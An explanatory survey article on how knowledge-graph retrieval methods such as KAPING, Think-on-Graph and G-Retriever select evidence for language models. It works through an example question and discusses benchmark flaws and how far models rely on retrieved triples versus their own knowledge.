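# How graph retrieval chooses evidence and how far language models follow it

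## Knowledge graphs, retrieval and the path from question to answer

Retrieval-augmented generation is a way of answering questions with a language model in which a search comes first. A program, the retriever, looks for material that bears on the question and places it in the model's prompt. The model, in the role of reader, then writes the answer. The retrieved material in the prompt is the context. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Their retriever picked the passages closest in meaning to the question, and their reader, a model with 400 million parameters, took in each passage together with the question. The probability of an answer was a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

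p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The first factor belongs to the retriever and the second to the reader, so a wrong answer can come from either.

A model that gets no context gives a closed-book answer, using only its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can state from its trained weights. On Natural Questions, a set of queries that people had typed into Google, the retrieval system of Lewis and colleagues matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, against 36.6% for the best closed-book model in the comparison, which had 11 billion parameters. A model still uses its parametric knowledge when it gets context. The same retrieval system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

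Retrieving passages works well when one passage holds the answer, but many questions need two or more facts that no text states together. *Simple Is Effective* (Li, Miao and Li, 2024) gives the example of a question about the most famous painting by a contemporary of Michelangelo and Raphael. A text search for those two names finds texts about them, but the answer concerns a third painter whom the question doesn't mention. A knowledge graph makes such connections explicit. Its nodes are entities, and its labelled edges are the relations between them. Each fact is a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity). Two triples that share an entity are connected, so a program can follow the edges from one to the other. Each step along an edge is called a hop. Some graphs, such as Freebase and Wikidata, are public collections; in other systems a language model extracts the triples from text.

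Triples are also shorter than prose, but answers based on them can be less accurate. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, turned 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles into a graph and asked a small model multiple-choice questions about them. The model scored 60.17% with no retrieval, 93.38% with text passages and 89.71% with the graph method from He, Tian and colleagues' *G-Retriever* (2024). The graph method used a context of 875 tokens, compared with 2,814 for the passages. It selects part of the graph without training, then uses a trained encoder to condense that part into an extra input, which the model receives alongside the written triples. Poulenard and colleagues attributed the gap between graph and passages to facts lost when text became triples. Each question rested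 on a single article, which favours passages, as they intended. Graph retrieval did better than plain similarity search in a different task, writing secure program code. When Gadey, Tohn and colleagues (2026), in *SEEK*, replaced their graph-guided retrieval with similarity search, the share of programs that were both correct and secure fell from 77.45% to 73.40%. The case for graphs in question answering therefore rests mainly on questions that need several connected facts.

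### One question and eight triples

One such question is "In which country was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" A graph of eight triples is enough to show where retrievers succeed and fail on it.

| Triple | Hop that reaches it | On the answer path |
|---|---|---|
| (Sydney Opera House, architect, Jørn Utzon) | 1 | yes |
| (Sydney Opera House, located in, Sydney) | 1 | no |
| (Sydney Opera House, opened, 1973) | 1 | no |
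| (Jørn Utzon, place of birth, Copenhagen) | 2 | yes |
| (Jørn Utzon, award, Pritzker Prize) | 2 | no |
| (Jørn Utzon, child, Jan Utzon) | 2 | no |
| (Sydney, country, Australia) | 2 | no |
| (Copenhagen, country, Denmark) | 3 | yes |

The answer path consists of the triples that lead from the opera house to Denmark. Any other triple that a retriever returns is a distractor triple.

A system that answers from a graph first matches the name in the question to a node, called the query entity. This step is entity linking. The system then gathers candidate triples from the neighbourhood, the nodes and edges near the query entity, and selects some of them to form the subgraph. It then writes the subgraph as text, a step called serialisation. Li and colleagues' prompt lists the triples in brackets, one per line, followed by the question and an instruction to answer from them. Finally, the reader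 answers. Two measures describe the subgraph. Recall is the share of the triples needed to answer the question that the retriever found, and precision is the share of the retrieved triples that are needed.

Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, give an example of how much the final answer can depend on the context. They asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, where the musician Alex Chilton died. Without any context, it answered that he died in a car accident in 1979. Given four triples about his death, it answered correctly that he died in New Orleans in 2010 of a heart attack. When they put false values into the same triples, it answered that he died in Los Angeles in 2000 of pancreatic cancer. This is one hand-picked example, so it doesn't show how often models follow the context when it conflicts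 with their parametric knowledge.

### Matching the question to a node

Entity linking usually compares spellings or embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *BYOKG-RAG* (2025) offers both methods and by default keeps the three best nodes for each name. It gives the example of matching "Jamaican people" to "Jamaica". Keeping several candidates is sensible because the rest of the search starts from the chosen nodes and cannot easily recover from a bad choice.

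Suppose the linker matches the Sydney question to the city of Sydney. The triple (Sydney, country, Australia) is one hop away, and it is true and names a country. Denmark is now four hops away, and the first hop runs backwards along the "located in" edge. Better selection among the nearby triples would not help, since none of them is relevant to the question.

Shared names are one common cause of such errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, cite the test question "What does George Wilson do for a living?", which could refer to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, another in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace*, or several athletes. Reference answers can also confuse entities that share a name, such as Atlanta in Georgia and Atlanta in Michigan. *GRASP* (2026) inspected 50 wrong answers and attributed six to this kind of mistake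 in the reference answer. Misspellings cause errors too. *Graph-Embedding Empowered Entity Retrieval* (2025) describes a search for "mr rourke fantasy island" in which a misspelling led to the wrong entity.

The effect of entity linking errors depends on the system and the questions. For one system tested on the GrailQA question set, *Which bird does not have wings* (2026) attributes 25.67% of the errors to entity linking. Baek and colleagues measured the effect more directly on Mintaka, a set of complex questions over Wikidata. The answer lay within one hop of the query entities for 40% of the questions when the correct entities were supplied by hand, but for only 22% with an automatic linker. Accuracy fell by less. For example, one reader with 2.7 billion parameters dropped from 32.94% to 26.87%, still well above its closed-book accuracy of 19.76%.

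Most published scores leave out this loss. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual practice of assuming that the entities in the question are already matched to the correct nodes, and the main results of Baek and colleagues rest on the same assumption. A system in ordinary use, where nobody labels the entities, should do worse than its published score.

### The question sets WebQSP and CWQ

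Two question sets dominate the field. WebQSP (WebQuestionsSP) has 4,737 questions collected through Google's search suggestions. Each comes with a query that fetches the answer from Freebase, written in the graph query language SPARQL. Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, built the second set, Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), from the first. They extended the queries by machine and paid crowd workers to express the extended queries in natural English, which gave 34,689 questions.

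In 45% of CWQ questions, the program extends the query by composition, replacing an entity with a description that picks out the same entity. "Where was Jørn Utzon born?" would become "Where was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" Another 45% add a second condition that the answer must meet, and the rest use superlatives or comparisons. Talmor and Berant concede that this makes the mix of questions artificial. The extended questions also tend to need more hops. *Enrich-on-Graph* (2025) reports that 65.49% of WebQSP questions need one hop and the other 34.51% need two, whereas 20.75% of CWQ questions need three or four.

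Every question has a formal query, so researchers know the reference path and can tell whether retrieval or reading failed. *Reward on Path* (2026) did this for a system that generates relation paths and then answers from them. The system gave a less than perfect answer on 30% of WebQSP questions and 46% of CWQ questions. On WebQSP, 42.4% of those failures occurred because no generated path matched the reference, and 57.6% because the reader failed even though it had the right path. On CWQ, the two causes were nearly equally common.

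*STEM* (2026) breaks down its WebQSP results by whether the retrieval and the answer were right. Both were right for 83.01% of the questions and both were wrong for 5.53%. For another 7.34%, the retrieval was wrong but the answer was right, which the paper attributes largely to the model's parametric knowledge. The model therefore answered correctly on more than half of the questions where retrieval failed, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it used the retrieved context.

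The answer keys are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues checked samples by hand and judged only 52% of the WebQSP examples and 49.33% of the CWQ examples correct. The listed answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005. The listed answer for the current president of Peru is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, so a model that names the actual current president is marked wrong. *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (2025) also reports that more than half of the WebQSP test questions, or variants of them, appear in the CWQ training set, and that the reverse is true. A retriever trained on one set may therefore do well on the other because its training included the same questions. Comparing systems on the same questions is still useful, but small differences in score are weak evidence that one system is better.

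### Everything within k hops

The simplest retriever starts at the query entity, follows every edge in either direction, repeats this from each node it reaches, and stops after k rounds. It then puts everything it has crossed into the prompt, without selection.

On the Sydney graph, one hop yields three triples, only one of them on the answer path. Two hops yield seven, which include Utzon, Copenhagen and (Sydney, country, Australia), but the triple that leads to Denmark is one hop further out. Recall is two out of three and precision two out of seven. The reader has to name a country, and the only one in the context is Australia, which is wrong. A model that knows where Copenhagen is can still answer Denmark by supplying the last step from its parametric knowledge, but a model that uses only the triples can't name any country except Australia.

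Raising k to three fixes this and adds only one more triple. In a real graph, it would add far more. If every node leads to 30 new ones, the first hop reaches 30 nodes, the second 900 and the third 27,000, so the three triples that matter are among nearly 28,000. Recall would be perfect, but precision would be about one in nine thousand.

Thirty edges is well above the average for Freebase. The version that Luo and colleagues describe has about 88 million entities and 126 million triples, or fewer than three edges per entity. But people ask about well-known things, which have many edges. Baek and colleagues report that for 27% of WebQSP questions, the entities in the question have more than 1,000 triples. The WebQSP graphs that He and colleagues used were cut to within two hops of the question's entities and still averaged 1,371 nodes and 4,252 edges. Reaching that many nodes in two hops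 implies roughly 37-fold growth per hop, so a third hop at the same rate would bring the average to around 50,000 nodes.

The two-hop graphs averaged 100,627 tokens when written out as text. Many current models accept a prompt of that length, but it is still expensive, and irrelevant triples may still mislead the model. Baek and colleagues saw signs of this with far fewer triples. Most of their models did best with five or ten, and the OPT models got clearly worse at 15 and 30.

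### Ranking triples by their text

The obvious remedy is to keep only the triples that resemble the question, as Baek and colleagues did with KAPING. This method writes each triple near the query entity as a line of text, embeds the line and the question, and scores the triple by the similarity of the two embeddings. It then puts the ten highest-scoring triples in the prompt, above the question. KAPING uses an existing embedding model and reader without further training.

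The method raised average accuracy across eleven language models on WebQSP from 29.55% closed-book to 47.94%. Ten triples drawn at random from around the same entity gave 37.22%, so a good part of the gain came from having any facts about the right entity, and the rest came from the ranking. On Mintaka, where the questions are harder, the average rose from 26.16% to 32.27%, and the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, improved only from 56.33% to 56.86%. When none of the retrieved triples contained the answer, a smaller version of GPT-3 did worse than it had with no context.

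KAPING retrieves only triples within one hop of the entities in the question. For the Sydney question, it would have three candidates, none of which mentions Copenhagen or Denmark. Baek and colleagues knew that a second hop would raise the share of answerable Mintaka questions from 40% to 62%, but their ranking method could not take advantage of this. With two-hop candidates, the ten top-ranked triples included one with the answer for 26.65% of Mintaka questions, compared with 25.44% with one hop. On WebQSP, the figure fell from 60.56% to 58.47%.

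Ranking triples by how many words they share with the question, a crude substitute for comparing embeddings, shows what goes wrong. The question has six content words: country, architect, Sydney, Opera, House and born. The architect triple contains four of them, the location and opening-year triples contain three each, (Sydney, country, Australia) contains two, and (Copenhagen, country, Denmark) contains one. The other three triples, including Utzon's birthplace, contain none. A retriever that keeps the top five therefore returns the first and last steps of the answer path without the middle one. The retrieved triples show that Utzon was the architect and that Copenhagen is in Denmark, but none connects Utzon to Copenhagen. They do form a complete path from the opera house to Australia, which is the wrong answer.

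A real embedding model would place "born" close to "place of birth" and probably move Utzon's birthplace up the list, which might be enough in a graph of eight triples. But in a full graph, the two-hop neighbourhood of the opera house also includes people born in Sydney, because they share an edge with the city. Each of their triples has the form (someone, place of birth, Sydney), which matches the question in both the relation and the city. Utzon's triple names a man and a city that the question does not mention. It is relevant only because another triple identifies him as the architect, and a score computed from each triple's text alone cannot take that into account.

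## How Think-on-Graph lets the language model choose each edge

A search that moves one hop at a time can use each triple it finds to judge the next. Once it has reached Jørn Utzon, it compares the edge to his birthplace only with the other edges at the nodes it has kept. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) builds such a search and lets a language model choose the edges. The model needs no extra training and also writes the answer, so it is both retriever and reader.

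The method is a form of beam search, which builds paths step by step and keeps only the N best after each step. N is the width of the beam. The search would follow a single path if N were one, and would collect everything within k hops if N had no limit. Sun and colleagues used a width of three and a maximum of three hops.

### What happens at each hop

The model first picks out the entities named in the question, and the search starts at their nodes. Each hop then has five steps:

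1. The system lists the relations at each current node, in both directions, using fixed queries to the graph.
2. The model reads the question, the name of the node and the list of relations, and rates the most useful relations between 0 and 1. The system keeps the best N.
3. The system looks up the entities to which these relations lead.
4. The model rates the entities in the same way, and the system again keeps the best N.
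5. The model reads the triples on the surviving paths and judges whether they are enough, together with its own knowledge, to answer the question.

If the model outputs yes, it writes the answer from those triples and its own knowledge. If it outputs no, the search goes one hop further from the surviving entities. If the search reaches the maximum depth without a yes, the model answers from its own knowledge alone.

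Choosing relations before entities shortens the prompts. A city may have thousands of neighbours in the graph but far fewer kinds of relation, and dropping a relation removes all the entities reached through it.

### The Sydney question with a beam of two

The opera house has only three relations in the example graph, so a width of three would keep them all, but with a width of two the model must drop one. Suppose it keeps "architect" and "located in", which lead to Utzon and Sydney. At the second hop it keeps "place of birth" from Utzon and "country" from Sydney, which lead to Copenhagen and Australia. The prompt now holds four triples, two of them on the answer path, so recall is two thirds and precision is one half.

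The model must now judge whether it has enough information to answer. The triples don't include Copenhagen's country, but the prompt allows the model to use its own knowledge, so it may stop and answer Denmark. If it continues, the third hop can add (Copenhagen, country, Denmark) and complete the answer path.

Suppose that at the first hop the model is looking for a country and rates "located in" and "opened" above "architect". A capable model would probably avoid this mistake when the question contains the word "architect", but relation labels in Freebase can be as obscure as "sports.fight_song.sports_team". The search then drops Utzon and continues from Sydney and 1973. It could return to the opera house along the "located in" edge at the second hop and reach Utzon at the third, but Denmark is two hops further and the search is limited to three, so the full answer path can no longer get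 into the prompt.

A wider beam makes such losses less likely. When Sun and colleagues kept only the most plausible path at each depth, ChatGPT's accuracy on a sample of 1,000 CWQ questions fell from 58.8% to 30.1%, below the 37.6% it scored without a graph.

### Counting the model calls

At each hop, the model needs up to N calls to rate relations, because each current node gets its own prompt. It needs up to N more to rate the entities behind the chosen relations, and one to judge whether the evidence is enough. That makes 2N + 1 calls per hop, or 2ND + D over D hops. Writing the answer takes one more:

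maximum number of calls = 2ND + D + 1

With a width and depth of three, this gives 18 + 3 + 1 = 22 calls, compared with one for a closed-book answer. Many searches stop early, so the average was 14.3 calls on CWQ and 11.2 on WebQSP.

Sun and colleagues also tested a variant, ToG-R, in which the model rates only relations. The model is given the chains of relations and all the entities at their ends. If it can't answer yet, the system picks N of those entities at random and continues from them. This removes the N calls for rating entities at each hop, so the maximum number of calls falls to ND + D + 1, or 13. The variant assumes that entities reached by the same relation are of the same kind and have similar relations, so the choice between them matters little. On the Sydney graph the random choice does no harm, because each relation on the answer path leads to a single entity. But the search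 could miss the answer if a question asked about one particular building among dozens by the same architect.

A small embedding model can also rate the edges, which cuts the maximum number of language model calls to four. Accuracy with ChatGPT then fell from 76.2% to 66.3% on WebQSP and from 58.8% to 51.7% on CWQ. Choosing edges with the language model therefore works better than choosing them by text similarity, even when both methods search hop by hop. The comparison doesn't show whether this is because the language model understands the labels better or because it already has an idea of the answer.

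### The 2023 results and later reruns

With GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, Think-on-Graph scored 67.6% on CWQ and 82.6% on WebQSP. GPT-4 reasoning step by step without the graph scored 46.0% and 67.3%. The best earlier systems, which were trained for the task, scored 70.4% and 82.1%. The relation-only variant of Think-on-Graph scored 69.5% on CWQ, compared with 67.6% for the standard version, although one table in the paper swaps these two scores.

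Li and colleagues could not reproduce Think-on-Graph's performance with its published code, so they quoted the original figures in their comparison. They also point out that the scores for the systems they compared are presented as measuring whether the top answer is right, but count a response as correct if a right answer appears anywhere in it.

*Cognition on Graph* (2026) reran Think-on-Graph with a newer open model, Qwen3-32B, and with Wikidata instead of Freebase. Think-on-Graph scored 28.4% on CWQ, below the model's closed-book score of 32.4%, and beat closed-book by less than one point on WebQSP. The change of graph probably explains only part of the weak result, because when Sun and colleagues made the same switch with ChatGPT, CWQ accuracy fell by about four points but stayed well above closed-book. The size of the original gain is therefore uncertain and seems to depend heavily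 on the model and the set-up.

### What a right answer shows

In Think-on-Graph, the model uses its parametric knowledge to help choose edges, can use it to fill gaps in the retrieved triples, and relies on it entirely to answer when the search fails.

The influence of the model's prior knowledge is hardest to detect in the choice of edges. The prompt for rating relations names the current node but leaves out the path that led to it. When the search reaches Utzon, the prompt contains his name, the question and a list of relations, and the model has to infer how he relates to the question. A model that already associates the opera house with a Danish architect has a good reason to choose "place of birth", but one that has never come across Utzon has only the word "born" in the question to go on. The search may therefore succeed most often on questions the model could have answered without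 the graph, and a correct path in the prompt is not independent evidence for the answer.

Sun and colleagues found that roughly 20% of the correct answers came from the model's own knowledge alone, and about 7% combined that knowledge with the retrieved paths. For example, one question asked for the home state of the team whose fight song is "Renegade". The search stopped at the Pittsburgh Steelers, and the model supplied Pennsylvania. In about 21% of the correct cases, the explored paths shared no relation with the reference path. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the system finds new routes through the graph, but some of these cases could equally be answers that the model already knew.

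The search itself may be able to answer a much smaller share of questions than the headline scores suggest. In *R2-KG*, Jo, Choi and colleagues (2025) reran Think-on-Graph with GPT-4o and counted every fallback to memory as a refusal to answer. Under this rule, the system answered only 58.8% of WebQSP questions, and 89.1% of those answers included at least one correct entity. The search therefore led to a correct entity on about 52% of all the WebQSP questions. The system answered only 24.5% of a set of three-hop film questions from MetaQA.

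In other cases the graph clearly does determine the answer. When asked for the Philadelphia Phillies' spring training stadium without a graph, the model answered Spectrum Field, which was the current name according to Sun and colleagues. With Think-on-Graph it answered Bright House Field, an older name that was still in Freebase. The outdated answer counted as correct because the answer key also came from Freebase. We can see the graph's influence here because the two answers differ. When they agree, as they would if the model could already answer without the graph that Utzon was born in Denmark, we need another kind of test, such as deleting the relevant triples, to tell whether the graph mattered.

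Sun and colleagues argue that the visible paths let users trace an answer and correct faulty triples, and the outdated stadium name shows how that can work. But a visible path doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

### Agents that can turn back

R2-KG, by Jo and colleagues, changes both the irreversible pruning and the fallback to memory. It divides the work between two models. A cheaper model, the Operator, explores the graph and can expand any entity it has seen, including those it passed over earlier. On the Sydney question, an Operator that went to Sydney first could return to the opera house and follow "architect" instead. When the Operator rates the evidence as sufficient, it calls a stronger model, the Supervisor, which either answers or suggests where to look next. If the system has no answer after 15 rounds, it abstains.

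With GPT-4o in both roles, R2-KG answered 85.3% of WebQSP questions, while Think-on-Graph answered 58.8%. Both had a hit rate of 89.1% on the questions they answered. R2-KG also answered 98.3% of the three-hop film questions. Its gain over Think-on-Graph can't be credited to turning back alone, because using two models, feedback and a higher step limit may also have contributed.

*Cognition on Graph* gives some reason to doubt that turning back matters much by itself. Its agent plans its search, reads Wikipedia articles as well as the graph, and keeps a list of postponed entities it can return to from a dead end. Removing the step that diagnoses failures and changes course lowered average accuracy over six question sets from 56.3% to 54.4%, while removing the Wikipedia text lowered it to 48.4%. In a sample of correct answers checked by hand, the reasoning was flawed or partly invented in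 3.6% of cases for this agent and 12.7% for a successor of Think-on-Graph that also reads text.

An agent can also choose a region of the graph and leave the individual edges to a fixed procedure. SEEK, Gadey and colleagues' system for writing secure code, works on a graph of known types of software weakness. A planning model predicts which weaknesses the requested program is likely to have. The fixed procedure searches only the corresponding parts of the graph and ranks the stored examples of vulnerabilities and their fixes. Another model then checks the prediction and the examples, and can trigger one new plan. If nothing passes the check, the code-writing model receives only the original request. With the open model Gemma 4 31B, the share of programs that were both correct and secure rose from 64.68% without retrieval to 77.45%. SEEK also reached 85.2% on 13 weakness types for which the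 graph held no directly linked examples, so the system had to rely on related types.

### Training a model to explore

Think-on-Graph prompts a general-purpose model, whereas *Reasoning by Exploration* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, to do the search. At each step, the model reads the question, the paths so far and the neighbours of their end points. In the same call, it lists the answers it has found and the paths to extend, so each hop takes one call, where Think-on-Graph may need seven. The search ends when the model lists no more paths or reaches a step limit, and the final answer combines all the answers found along the way. The method can therefore find all the answers to a question even when they lie at different distances in the graph.

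The training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate correct steps, which include those on every path under a set length that reaches an answer, not only the shortest. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct answers and useful paths, and penalises it for wrong answers and paths containing triples that don't exist in the graph.

The trained model scored 89.13% on WebQSP and 66.49% on CWQ, compared with 58.96% and 31.49% for the same model without training or a graph. However, one reward is for correct answers that the current step has not yet reached. Han and colleagues say this reward encourages the model to draw on its internal knowledge as well as the explored paths. A lucky guess or a remembered answer can therefore earn the same reward as an answer found in the graph.

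The best evidence that the model learned to search is its score on MetaQA, whose film graph it had not seen in training. After training only on WebQSP, it scored 93.90%, while the next best method scored 52.30%. Memory alone is unlikely to explain this score, because in tests by Jo and colleagues, GPT-4o mini without a graph was right on only 36.6% of the three-hop MetaQA questions it answered.

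## How G-Retriever selects one connected subgraph

Think-on-Graph chooses edges one hop at a time, so it may be unable to return to a useful edge it dropped early. G-Retriever, by He and colleagues, compares whole subgraphs. It marks the nodes and edges that most resemble the question, wherever they are in the graph, and looks for a connected subgraph that includes as many of them as possible with few edges. The selection needs no calls to a language model.

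### Prizes and costs

The system embeds the text of every node and edge in advance. When a question arrives, it embeds the question too and finds the k nodes and the k edges most similar to it. The most similar node gets a prize of k, the next gets k − 1, and so on down to 1. All other nodes get nothing. Edges get prizes in the same way, and every edge also has the same fixed cost, C. The system looks for the connected subgraph S with the highest score:

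score(S) = (sum of node prizes in S) + (sum of edge prizes in S) − C × (number of edges in S)

For WebQSP, He and colleagues gave prizes to three nodes and five edges and set the cost at 0.5.

G-Retriever treats this selection as a version of the prize-collecting Steiner tree problem. The ordinary Steiner tree problem is to connect a given set of points at the lowest total edge cost, passing through other points where that helps. In the prize-collecting version, each point has a prize, and the solution may leave out a point whose prize doesn't cover the cost of reaching it. The best solution has no loops, because an edge that closes a loop adds cost without reaching a new point. Finding the best solution is impractical on large graphs, so G-Retriever uses a fast approximate algorithm.

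The standard algorithm accepts prizes only on nodes. If an edge's prize is smaller than its cost, the system subtracts the prize from the cost. If the prize is larger, subtraction would give a negative cost, which the algorithm doesn't allow, so the system replaces the edge with a virtual node and connects it to each end of the original edge with a zero-cost edge. The virtual node's prize is the original edge's prize minus its cost, and choosing the node is equivalent to choosing that edge.

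### The Sydney question with prizes

Suppose "architect" has a prize of 3, "place of birth" has 2, and each of the two "country" edges has 1. The "country" edges get the same prize because the system embeds only an edge's label. All other prizes are zero, and each edge costs 0.6. The last column of the table shows what happens if "place of birth" has no prize.

| Subgraph, starting from the opera house | Edges | Score | Score if "place of birth" has no prize |
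|---|---|---|---|
| To Utzon | 1 | 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 | 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 |
| To Copenhagen | 2 | 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 | 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 |
| To Denmark | 3 | 6 − 1.8 = 4.2 | 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 |
| To Denmark, with a branch to Australia | 5 | 7 − 3.0 = 4.0 | 5 − 3.0 = 2.0 |

With the original prizes, G-Retriever selects the path to Denmark. It leaves out the branch to Australia, which would add a prize of 1 and two edges costing 1.2 in total, lowering the score by 0.2. The subgraph contains the whole answer path and no distractor triples. The virtual nodes give the same total of 4.2, with "architect" becoming a node worth 2.4, "place of birth" one worth 1.4 and "country" one worth 0.4.

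Without a prize for "place of birth", the two edges from Utzon to Denmark also cost 1.2 and add only 1 in prizes. The best subgraph is now the "architect" edge alone, which shows who the architect was but not where he was born. Lowering the edge cost doesn't help, because Denmark and Australia are now each reached through one edge without a prize and one "country" edge. A cost below 0.5 per edge includes both countries, and a cost above 0.5 excludes both.

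The example also leaves out node prizes, which could easily change the result. The question contains the word "Sydney", so the city's node would probably receive a prize. A prize of 1 would give the Australian branch a net value of 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the distractor triples would enter the prompt.

### What connectedness buys and what it costs

The two "country" edges are equally similar to the question, so ranking by similarity gives no basis for preferring Denmark to Australia. G-Retriever can separate them because one lies next to other relevant edges. It can also include a triple that doesn't resemble the question if that triple connects others that do. He and colleagues call such links bridges, and report that their subgraph contained the answer for 70.49% of WebQSP questions, against 60.81% for KAPING's ranked triples. *MEGA* (2026) applies the same optimisation to a graph of what AI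 agents have learned from earlier tasks, to find "bridging knowledge" that a similarity search would miss. It gives edges a higher cost when they represent weaker causal links, whereas G-Retriever uses the same cost for every edge.

Because the subgraph must be connected, a relevant fact has to be worth adding all the edges needed to reach it. With the WebQSP settings, a node with the lowest prize is worth including if it is one edge away from the rest of the subgraph, but if it is two edges away, adding it leaves the total score unchanged. If no path connects it to the rest of the subgraph, the system can't include it. The connecting edges may also be useless to the language model that reads the subgraph. On the cultural questions of Poulenard and colleagues, the model scored 73.10% with the Steiner subgraph as plain text, slightly below the 75.60% it scored with the most similar triples,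 chosen without regard to connections. Each of those questions was based on one article, so there was little to connect.

Some questions depend on edges that no similarity score would pick out. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on maps of fictional subway systems, with questions such as the shortest route between two stations using only air-conditioned lines. G-Retriever did worse than simpler methods that gave the model the whole graph. Petkar and colleagues suspect that it retrieved the wrong subgraphs, though they did not test this. Their explanation is plausible because the text of a station halfway along the route doesn't particularly resemble the question.

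Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *AGRAG* that the lowest-cost connection between relevant facts can be too sparse, especially for summarising. Their system starts from a short tree that joins the facts matched to the question, then adds neighbours whose scores, based on their position in the graph, are high relative to the cost of adding them. The result may contain loops. G-Retriever's edge prizes already allow loops to some extent, because an edge whose prize exceeds its cost is worth adding even if it closes a loop.

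A larger k gives prizes to more items and usually produces a larger subgraph. On WebQSP, accuracy rose from 69.77% at k = 3 to 72.48% at k = 10, then fell to 70.39% at k = 20. He et al. attribute the fall to excess information that distracts the model.

### A text list and a learned vector

G-Retriever passes the selected subgraph to the language model in two forms, one of which is a text list. The list numbers the nodes and then gives each edge as two node numbers and a relation. On the WebQSP dataset, selecting a subgraph shortens this text from about 100,000 tokens to an average of 610.

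The other is a single vector, an embedding of the whole subgraph. A graph neural network encodes the subgraph by updating each node's vector with information from its neighbours. The system averages the node vectors, and a small network called the projector converts the average to the size of one of the language model's word embeddings. The result is a soft prompt, an input learned in training instead of written in words, and it goes in front of the text as if it were an extra word. Training adjusts the graph network and the projector but leaves the reader, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, unchanged.

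The text matters a great deal when the model has to cite its evidence. He and colleagues asked models about graphs that describe the objects in an image, told them to list the nodes and edges that supported each answer, and checked 100 responses per system by hand. When a model received only a graph vector, 31% of the nodes and 12% of the edges it cited existed in the graph, and just 8% of its responses cited no invented nodes or edges. In one case it answered that the animal in the bushes was a deer and cited a deer node, but the graph contained an elephant. G-Retriever raised the three figures to 77%, 76% and 62%, so more than a third of its responses still cited something that wasn't in the graph. The other model received no text list, so the comparison shows the value of putting the graph into words but doesn't test the Steiner tree.

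On WebQSP, G-Retriever scored 70.49%, and 73.79% when the reader was also fine-tuned. The unchanged reader scored 61.16% from memory, but only 41.06% when its prompt included text from the graph without any selection. Before the reader was fine-tuned, selection and training together therefore added about nine points to the from-memory score.

### Testing what the vector carries

He and colleagues considered the vector and the text complementary, because removing either one lowered accuracy. On WebQSP, accuracy fell to 56.96% without the text, and to 54.62% when ten trainable vectors that did not depend on the graph replaced the graph network. The accuracy without the text is below the closed-book score, which is a reason to doubt that the vector conveys many facts.

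Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues found in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) that the vector is nearly the same for every question. The average similarity between vectors for different WebQSP questions was 0.996, where 1 means an identical direction. Giving the trained model a vector computed from another question's graph lowered accuracy by 0.55 points, less than the 1.04-point difference between two runs of the same model. Deleting the text lowered accuracy from 70.33% to 41.34%.

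They also trained a version in which a constant passes through the same projector in place of the encoded graph. It scored 71.25%, slightly above G-Retriever, and matched or slightly exceeded it on two other question sets. The replacement that He and colleagues tested did much worse, probably because it left out the projector as well as the graph. The trained model still depends on the vector, since setting it to zero lowered the score by at least 59 points on every question set. The vector seems to work as a general instruction on how to answer, and the facts come from the text.

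Di Francesco and colleagues found similarly uniform vectors in three later methods, including some that use many vectors per graph. They then changed the training so that the vectors differed between questions, but this did not reliably make the model use them. The model did use them on the image questions, where swapping in another graph's vector lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. However, overall accuracy was 72.50%, compared with 81.35% for the original G-Retriever.

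The results on cultural questions seem to show the opposite. Poulenard and colleagues got 86.13% with the vector and no text, a few points below the full system and well above the text alone. But the text-only version was untrained, while the other two were trained on the same kind of multiple-choice question. Some of the gain could come from learning how such questions work, and measuring how much would require a trained constant like the one in the later study. The vector may also carry more information when the model is trained without text. The graph network itself seems to have contributed little, since averaging the node embeddings and passing them through a single trained layer gave 88.90% without text, better than the full network.

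### Training a model to refine the subgraph

Because the prizes depend on similarity, errors in the embedding model carry over into the Steiner tree. Several later systems start from this tree and train a second model to improve it. *Align-GRAG* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write out the reasoning that links each training question to its correct answer, and trains a graph network to give high scores to nodes that resemble this reasoning. For a new question, the system keeps the highest-scoring nodes and their immediate neighbours.

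This raised WebQSP accuracy to 76.26%, against 73.66% for G-Retriever with a fine-tuned reader. Without the pruning, accuracy was 73.71%. Dropping the graph vector lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, consistent with the finding that most of the performance comes from the text. The advantage did not hold with another common type of graph network, where G-Retriever scored higher, 74.14% to 73.09%.

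Jin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering*, use a fine-tuned language model for the second step. It reads a Steiner subgraph averaging 32 nodes and writes the names of the nodes to keep. Training puts most of the weight on nodes that are correct answers. The model's selection averages 13 nodes and includes 67.84% of the correct answers, while a Steiner subgraph of similar size includes 51.76%. The selection doesn't have to be connected, so the model can leave out nodes that only link other nodes.

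The full system scored 76.97% on WebQSP, compared with 72.50% when the reader received the Steiner subgraph directly. Using an untrained language model in the same role lowered the score to 68.37%. On CWQ, the full system scored 55.71%, compared with 49.19% for G-Retriever with a fine-tuned reader.

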